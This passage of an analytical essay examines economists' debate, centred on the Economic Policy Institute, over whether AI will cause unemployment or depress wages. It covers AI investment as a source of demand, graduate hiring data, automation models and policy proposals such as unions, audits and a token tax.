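They would also have to recognize the problem in time. If AI raised potential output faster than the Federal Reserve realized, the Fed might keep interest rates too high for fear of inflation. The productivity statistics are too imprecise to rule out such a mistake. This doesn't refute the demand argument, but it limits the conclusion to the claim that AI need not cause mass joblessness if policy is good.

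### AI as a source of demand

So far AI has added to demand. AI-related spending supplied about half of American growth in 2025, according to an estimate given at the Economic Policy Institute webinar in May. Bivens's briefing notes explain the reasoning. He took the investment that AI might plausibly affect, including data centers, computers, software and research, and found that it had added about 0.35 percentage points more to growth than usual. He then estimated how much consumer spending depended on high share prices. Households own about $40 trillion of stock, and a return to more normal valuations would cost them about $10 trillion. People cut spending by about 2 cents for every dollar of stock wealth they lose, so spending would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. Together, the two effects account for 1 percentage point of the 2.2 percent total growth.

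The estimate is probably too high. In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, the slides for the briefing, Bivens calls both components "aggressive" and attributes only 50 to 60 percent of the rise in stocks since 2022 to AI-related companies. Much of the equipment is also imported, which reduces its contribution to American output. By March, though, he put the contribution at over a percentage point in the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*. Jason Furman reached a broadly similar answer by a different approach. Fortune (2025) reported his calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. But he thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth.

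Bivens considers this spending fragile. He estimates sustainable growth at a little under 2 percent a year, so losing a full percentage point would push unemployment up. AI could therefore raise unemployment by disappointing investors, even if it replaced no workers. EPI's remedy of lower interest rates and government aid would then fit the problem well.

### Hiring, layoffs and unemployment so far

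American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Four years after ChatGPT came out, the country does not have mass unemployment. The dispute is about whether AI has begun to displace particular workers, especially young graduates. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

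The best-known evidence of displacement comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, who used records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of older workers in the same occupations and of workers in less exposed ones. An occupation's exposure is an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or assist with. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to help with it, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

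Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, objected that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, as the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. In February 2026 the Stanford economists published a follow-up that looked at interest rates and other factors. They kept their main finding but said AI's effect could have started anytime from 2022 to 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026). A later start makes the finding more plausible, since few companies could have reorganized around AI by the end of 2022, but it also means AI can't explain the earliest part of the decline.

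In a post in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* series, EPI researchers tested whether AI was behind the weak job market by comparing young graduates with young people without degrees. If it were, graduates should have fared worse, because their jobs scored 1.00 for AI exposure and the others' scored −0.61, on a scale where zero is the average occupation. But unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups. In another post in the series, EPI attributes the weak market to a general fall in hiring. The share of jobs that employers fill each month dropped by 0.8 points between 2023 and 2026, to a level last seen in 2013 and 2014, and it fell furthest in leisure and hospitality, which has little to do with AI.

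EPI's comparison is useful but crude, because AI could be hurting graduates while something else hurts waiters and shop workers. Many graduates also work in jobs that AI barely affects, so the average could hide a sharp effect on young programmers. The Stanford comparison is finer, but like the robot study, it shows only that some workers fared worse than others. A young person who is not hired as a programmer may be working somewhere else.

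Layoffs caused by AI are also hard to count. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 5 million people in the country who leave or lose a job every month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, which more than offsets the layoffs for as long as the building continues. At EPI's May webinar, Bivens and Zipperer suspected some "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. That would make the count too high, but the count also omits people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI, who may be the larger group.

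The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US tried to estimate that group and found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired, with AI as a possible cause. This seems to conflict with EPI's finding that professional and managerial occupations have grown since 2023. One count is probably by industry and the other by occupation, since EPI's industry figures show employment down 1.8 percent in professional and business services and 8.5 percent in the information sector. An accountant at a hospital, for example, has a white-collar occupation but works in the health care industry.

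Over the same period, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Mishel and Bivens would predict this pattern of losses in one part of the economy and larger gains in others. These gains do not show that people shut out of office work found jobs as good as the ones they had trained for. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that nobody has detailed, timely data on how AI affects workers, so whether they did may remain unknown for some time.

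### When machines can do the new jobs too

All the offsets assume that extra spending creates work for people. Mishel and Bivens considered whether this could fail because consumers might "run out of things they want to buy", and reasonably doubted it. Anton Korinek's worry, that AI would take the newly created jobs too, is more serious.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of robots shows why this matters. In the model, an industry's output requires many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Automation changes employment as follows:

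*percentage change in jobs = −(newly automated tasks ÷ tasks people still do) + effects of higher output and changing prices*

Automating another 1 percent of all tasks eliminates 2 percent of jobs, before any offset, if people still do half of the tasks, and 10 percent if they do only a tenth. The same technological advance therefore eliminates a larger share of jobs as the remaining human work shrinks, and higher output helps workers only through the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Past evidence, including Autor and Salomons's, comes from economies where people still did a large share of the tasks.

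The demand argument weakens in a similar way. Workers now get about 53 percent of output, so $100,000 of new spending supports roughly $53,000 of pay. If their share fell to 5 percent, supporting the same pay would take over $1 million of new spending. Governments could keep raising demand, but most of the money would go to the owners of machines.

Economists disagree about whether automation would ever lead to mass unemployment. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theoretical work, firms can invent new tasks for people, which may restore labor's share of income. In Daniel Susskind's 2017 model, automation gradually reaches every kind of task and no new ones appear for people, so workers end up impoverished. Autor and Salomons cite both. Decades earlier, the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that new industries would be unable to employ everyone who wanted a job, but so far he has been wrong.

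The 4.4 million jobs added outside white-collar work since 2023 suggest that the American economy is still far from Susskind's model. They are weaker evidence about AI that could also do physical and personal work. If AI replaced those jobs too, governments could hire people directly, but would have to fund this by taxing what the machines produced. That comes close to the redistribution of ownership that EPI proposes for that case.

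## Worker power and policy as what decides the outcome

Avoiding mass unemployment would not ensure that workers gain from AI, because employers could keep most of the gains. Bivens and Zipperer argue in their 2024 Economic Policy Institute report that economists' views on who gains from a technology depend largely on which of two labor market models they start from.

### Two models of the labor market

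In the competitive model, employers bid against one another for workers until pay settles where supply meets demand, so each level of pay goes with only one level of employment. If a group's pay falls, either more people are offering that kind of work or employers want less of it. Economists can count the workers, so they deduce the change in demand from pay, and they usually attribute it to technology. In the Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, Mishel and Bivens object that this deduction works only if nothing else, such as unions, trade or minimum wages, affects pay.

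The other model includes employer power, which is employers' ability to set pay below what a fully competitive labor market would force them to pay. It doesn't require a town with only one employer. Changing jobs is costly for workers, who have to search, rearrange their commute and child care, and perhaps switch health insurance, so a firm can underpay them somewhat without losing many. In the simplest version:

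*pay = value of what the worker adds × e ÷ (1 + e)*

Here *e* is the percentage of its workforce that a firm eventually loses if it cuts pay by 1 percent. If *e* is 4, workers get 80 percent of what they add, and if *e* is 1, they get half. Those shares match the studies Mishel and Bivens cite, which found that employers hold wages 20 to 50 percent below the competitive level.

Suppose a worker adds $40 an hour to a firm's output and would quit if paid less than $25. Both sides gain from any wage in between. The economist Richard Lester called this the "range of indeterminacy" in 1952. A union contract or a minimum wage can raise pay within the range without eliminating the job. Bivens and Zipperer use this to explain why studies often find that large minimum-wage increases have no significant effect on employment. If new software then raises the worker's contribution to $44, competing employers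 would bid pay up to $44, but an employer with enough power could keep paying $25.

### Technology as a tool and as an alibi

Employers can also use technology to push pay down. The economist Samuel Bowles described two ways firms can get effort from their workers. They can pay well, so that workers fear losing the job, or they can watch closely enough to catch anyone who slacks. Cheaper surveillance makes the second approach more attractive, and a firm that adopts it can pay less even if output doesn't grow, so the productivity test would miss this kind of harm. Bivens and Zipperer note that measured productivity might even fall, since supervisors' hours count as work.

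Bivens and Zipperer's main example is the electronic recorder in long-haul trucks. Trucking companies first installed recorders to check that drivers took the rest that safety rules require. Many companies now value them as a way to avoid paying drivers for time when the truck isn't moving. But the same recorder could prove that a driver had waited hours at a port, as many did without pay in 2021 and 2022. Bivens and Zipperer think that the much stronger Teamsters union of the 1950s would have kept the device out.

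The example is good evidence that power matters, but it does not show that the technology is irrelevant. If a recorder lets a company make pay cuts it could not have made before, the recorder is a cause along with the weak union. The better argument for concentrating on power is the practical one that a strong union can also deal with the next device.

This helps explain why EPI calls technology an "alibi". People tend to see technological progress as something nobody chose and nobody should stop. If it caused low pay, the natural remedy would be more education for workers, and the politicians and employers who weakened unions or let inflation erode the minimum wage would bear no responsibility for it. Mishel and Bivens complain that this explanation amounts to telling workers they are to blame.

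### What held down median pay

Mishel and Bivens tried to measure how much those decisions cost workers in their 2021 report for the Economic Policy Institute. They compared net productivity (output per hour after allowing for the wear on buildings and equipment) with the hourly pay and benefits of the median worker, who earns more than half of all workers and less than the other half. Between 1979 and 2017, net productivity grew by 56 percent and median pay by 13 percent, a gap of 43 points. A chart from the report, the Economic Policy Institute's *Wage suppression*, puts the gap at $9.95 an hour. The amounts in the chart give these shares:

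| Cause | Hourly pay lost | Share of gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive unemployment | $2.31 | 23.2% |
| Weaker collective bargaining | $1.84 | 18.5% |
| Globalization | $1.29 | 13.0% |
| Noncompete agreements, outsourcing and similar practices | $2.13 | 21.4% |
| Automation and skill gaps | $0 | 0% |
| Unexplained | $2.38 | 23.9% |

The top three causes add up to 54.7 percent and all the identified causes to 76.1 percent, which matches the report's tables. The dollar gap is a little too large. Median pay was $20.48 in 1979, and 56 percent growth would have brought it to $31.95, not the $33.10 in the chart. Mishel and Bivens seem to have added 43 percent to the actual 2017 figure of $23.15. This inflates every dollar amount in the same proportion, so the shares are unaffected.

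The zero for automation has less support than the chart suggests. Mishel and Bivens assigned it only for 1995 to 2017, because productivity, investment and occupational churn had slowed. They made no estimate for 1979 to 1995, though they doubted that automation had mattered then either. The chart's note nevertheless says that automation "had no effect" over the whole period. The pay advantage of college graduates grew fastest in the years they left out, so the case for technology is strongest for those years.

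The other shares depend on judgment too. For unemployment, Mishel and Bivens assume that policymakers could have kept the average rate at 5.5 percent instead of 6.3. With a target of 5 percent, the estimated effect of unemployment on median pay rises from 10 to 18.3 percent, and the identified causes would explain about 95 percent of the gap. They took their estimates from separate studies and acknowledge some double counting. The breakdown is decent evidence that policy held down pay, but it can't rule out a substantial role for automation.

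### A much larger estimate for automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose robot study Mishel and Bivens had criticized, reached a very different result. In *New data suggest most of the growth in the wage gap* (Dizikes, 2022), Acemoglu says automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the change in inequality between groups of American workers from 1980 to about 2016. He and Restrepo divided workers into roughly 500 groups by education, age, gender, ethnicity and immigration status, and used data on 49 industries. They estimate that automation lowered the wages of men without a high school degree by 8.8 percent.

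Their central measure is "task displacement", which counts lost tasks and not lost jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"* (2022) defines it, for each group, as a sum over all industries:

*task displacement = sum of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry × the group's relative specialization in routine jobs there × percentage fall in labor's share of the industry's income)*

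Imagine a group that earns 30 percent of its pay in car manufacturing and is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the industry's average worker. If labor's share of the industry's income falls by 20 percent, car manufacturing adds 0.3 × 1.5 × 20, or 9 percent, to the group's task displacement.

The two sides disagree partly because they are explaining different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo ask why some groups' wages rose relative to others', while Mishel and Bivens ask why the median worker's pay fell behind productivity. Automation could explain most of the change in relative wages but much less of the gap between median pay and productivity, which also includes soaring executive pay and the shift of income from wages to profits.

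Acemoglu and Restrepo treat a fall in labor's share as a sign that machines have taken over tasks, while EPI's economists see it as a result of lost bargaining power. If meatpacking companies broke their unions and cut pay without buying any machines, labor's share would fall, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula would count the change as automation. They partly guard against this with a second version that uses only the part of the fall they attribute to automation. This makes their result harder to dismiss, although weak unions may also have made it easier for firms to automate.

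The slowdown in productivity does not rule out automation as a cause of wage inequality. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021) argues that large changes in wage inequality can accompany modest productivity gains, as with "so-so" technologies such as self-checkout. Mishel and Bivens assume the opposite when they estimate automation's contribution at zero, which is probably too low. But the paper's estimate of 50 to 70 percent can't simply replace theirs in EPI's table. Acemoglu says that the study does not eliminate other explanations and that labor's bargaining power affects the pace of automation.

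### The policies, and the hiring-software example

EPI's policies mostly make it easier for workers to turn down a bad offer. Low unemployment means other jobs are available. Unions let workers refuse together, and minimum wages make the lowest offers illegal. More generous unemployment insurance gives people time to look for a good job, and workers lose less by leaving a job when their health and retirement benefits don't depend on an employer. Bivens and Zipperer argue that the same measures would remove much of the harm to workers whom technology displaces. One practical obstacle, according to the Economic Security Project, which proposes similar measures for AI, is that most unemployed people may not apply for unemployment benefits.

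Bivens and Zipperer use hiring software to explain why they prefer broad policies to rules about a particular technology. In the mid-2010s, many employers used programs that rejected applicants who had been out of work for six months. Some people proposed banning the practice, but Bivens and Zipperer thought a ban would only change who got the jobs. If 150 people apply for 100 jobs, 50 won't get one whatever the software does, and employers would soon find another way to screen applicants, such as requiring degrees the work didn't need. More spending in the economy would have created more jobs. As unemployment fell later in the decade, long-term unemployment fell even faster.

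The argument is right about the number of jobs, but it gives too little weight to how they are shared out. Ten people each out of work for two months are probably better off, taken together, than one person out of work for twenty months and nine who lose nothing. The example also works best for problems caused by a shortage of jobs. Racial discrimination by hiring software would persist at full employment, and Bivens and Zipperer do want targeted measures against it. They would make firms legally responsible for their software's decisions and allow regulators to audit the software.

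### Harms at work and rules for AI

*Federal AI legislation* (Oakford, Bivens and McNicholas 2024) looked more closely at what employers already do with AI. In warehouses, handheld scanners track how fast people work, and companies use the data to set quotas and punish workers. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, found that 1 in 15 Amazon employees at large sites has a recordable injury each year, and it blamed surveillance and constantly changing quotas. About two-thirds of call-center workers in one survey said automated monitoring made their jobs more stressful. A nurses' union surveyed nurses whose employers used algorithms to judge how sick patients were, and nearly 70 percent said their own assessments did not match the computer's.

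These reports come largely from organizations that campaign for workers, and they can't separate the effect of AI from that of harsh management. That fits EPI's argument, since bosses set punishing quotas long before AI. Oakford and his coauthors warn that Congress could be playing "whack-a-mole" if it bans one use of AI at a time. They point out that when Congress wrote the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal wage law, it chose a broad definition of employment over a list of tricks employers might use to avoid coverage.

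Even so, the Economic Policy Institute report recommends some rules for AI, including standard audits and a public register of how companies use it. This is a small change from March 2024, when Bivens and Zipperer wrote that "very little AI-specific labor market policy" would do much to help workers. By spring 2026 EPI was leading about 40 organizations in a letter urging Congress to act on AI, which was spreading at "breakneck speed". EPI updated its page for the letter, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), on May 7, the same day Bivens and Zipperer said their alarm level was "pretty low". The two positions clearly differ in tone, but they are compatible if the danger is surveillance and unfair dismissal, not mass joblessness.

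When someone asked at the Economic Policy Institute webinar that day how to check AI companies, the answer included a "token tax" to slow the use of AI. Tokens are the small chunks of text that AI models process, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. EPI's notes give no rate or design. The idea fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. If technology raises living standards and policy determines who benefits, taxing every use of AI gives up some of the gains without changing how employers and workers divide them. The tax makes more sense as a way to give workers more time if adoption outpaces their ability to adjust, a danger that EPI has mostly played down.

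Others would go further. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) proposes "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts" for AI's effects on workers. If automation differs from other innovation, as Acemoglu believes, policy could favor tools that help workers over tools that replace them. But it is hard to tell the two apart in advance. Marty Manley, a former union organizer writing for American Compass, a conservative think tank, notes that the number of American bank tellers doubled to about 600,000 between 1970 and 2010 despite cash machines, because banks opened more branches. Mobile banking then helped cut the number of full-time tellers to about 347,000 by 2024. A government trying to steer banking technology in 1990 could easily have misjudged its effect on tellers.

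Manley is just as doubtful about EPI's main remedy. Unions represent fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers, and American law generally has them bargain with one company at a time, so a firm that agrees to limits on AI may lose business to rivals that don't. He counts 40,000 to 90,000 newly organized workers a year in a private sector of 135 million. Even at the higher number, and with no losses elsewhere, raising the unionized share by one percentage point would take 15 years. Bivens and Zipperer can point to the Hollywood writers, whose contract lets them use AI but stops studios from using it to deny them credit. Few other workers are as well organized. EPI wants to change labor law, including to allow bargaining across whole industries, but its preferred bill, the PRO Act, has stalled in Congress.

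### If workers become replaceable

In an endnote to their 2017 Economic Policy Institute report, Mishel and Bivens wrote that more bargaining power can secure good jobs as long as institutions and bargaining power affect wages and automation "has not made workers obsolete at living wages". They thought both conditions were clearly met. If technology did make some workers unemployable at living wages, they wrote, a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might be the only kind of policy that could support them. In the main text they had dismissed such schemes as "utopian".

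The second condition matters because bargaining can change a worker's pay only within the range where the worker is still worth hiring. In the earlier example, a union could raise pay from $25 to nearly $40. If an AI system could do the same work for $15 an hour, the employer would have no reason to pay even $25, and the worker would lose the job if the minimum wage were $20. A union could protect the job for a while by blocking the system, as long as competitors without unions didn't adopt it. Even without AI that can do nearly all work, the condition could fail for call-center staff or junior programmers while still holding for nurses. EPI's policies would then protect some workers much better than others.

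The 2026 answer, that ownership would have to be redistributed, goes beyond a basic income. A basic income leaves the machines with their owners and depends on each government's willingness to keep taxing them. Shares in the companies would give people a lasting claim on profits and perhaps some control. The webinar notes do not explain how the transfer would happen. Timing may be the hardest part, because workers have often won political concessions partly because they could threaten to strike, and they would lose that power just as they came to need redistribution. Manley quotes the head of an AI company as warning that "ordinary people will lose their economic leverage, which breaks democracy". If that is even partly right, waiting for proof that AI is different could leave workers too weak to win redistribution.
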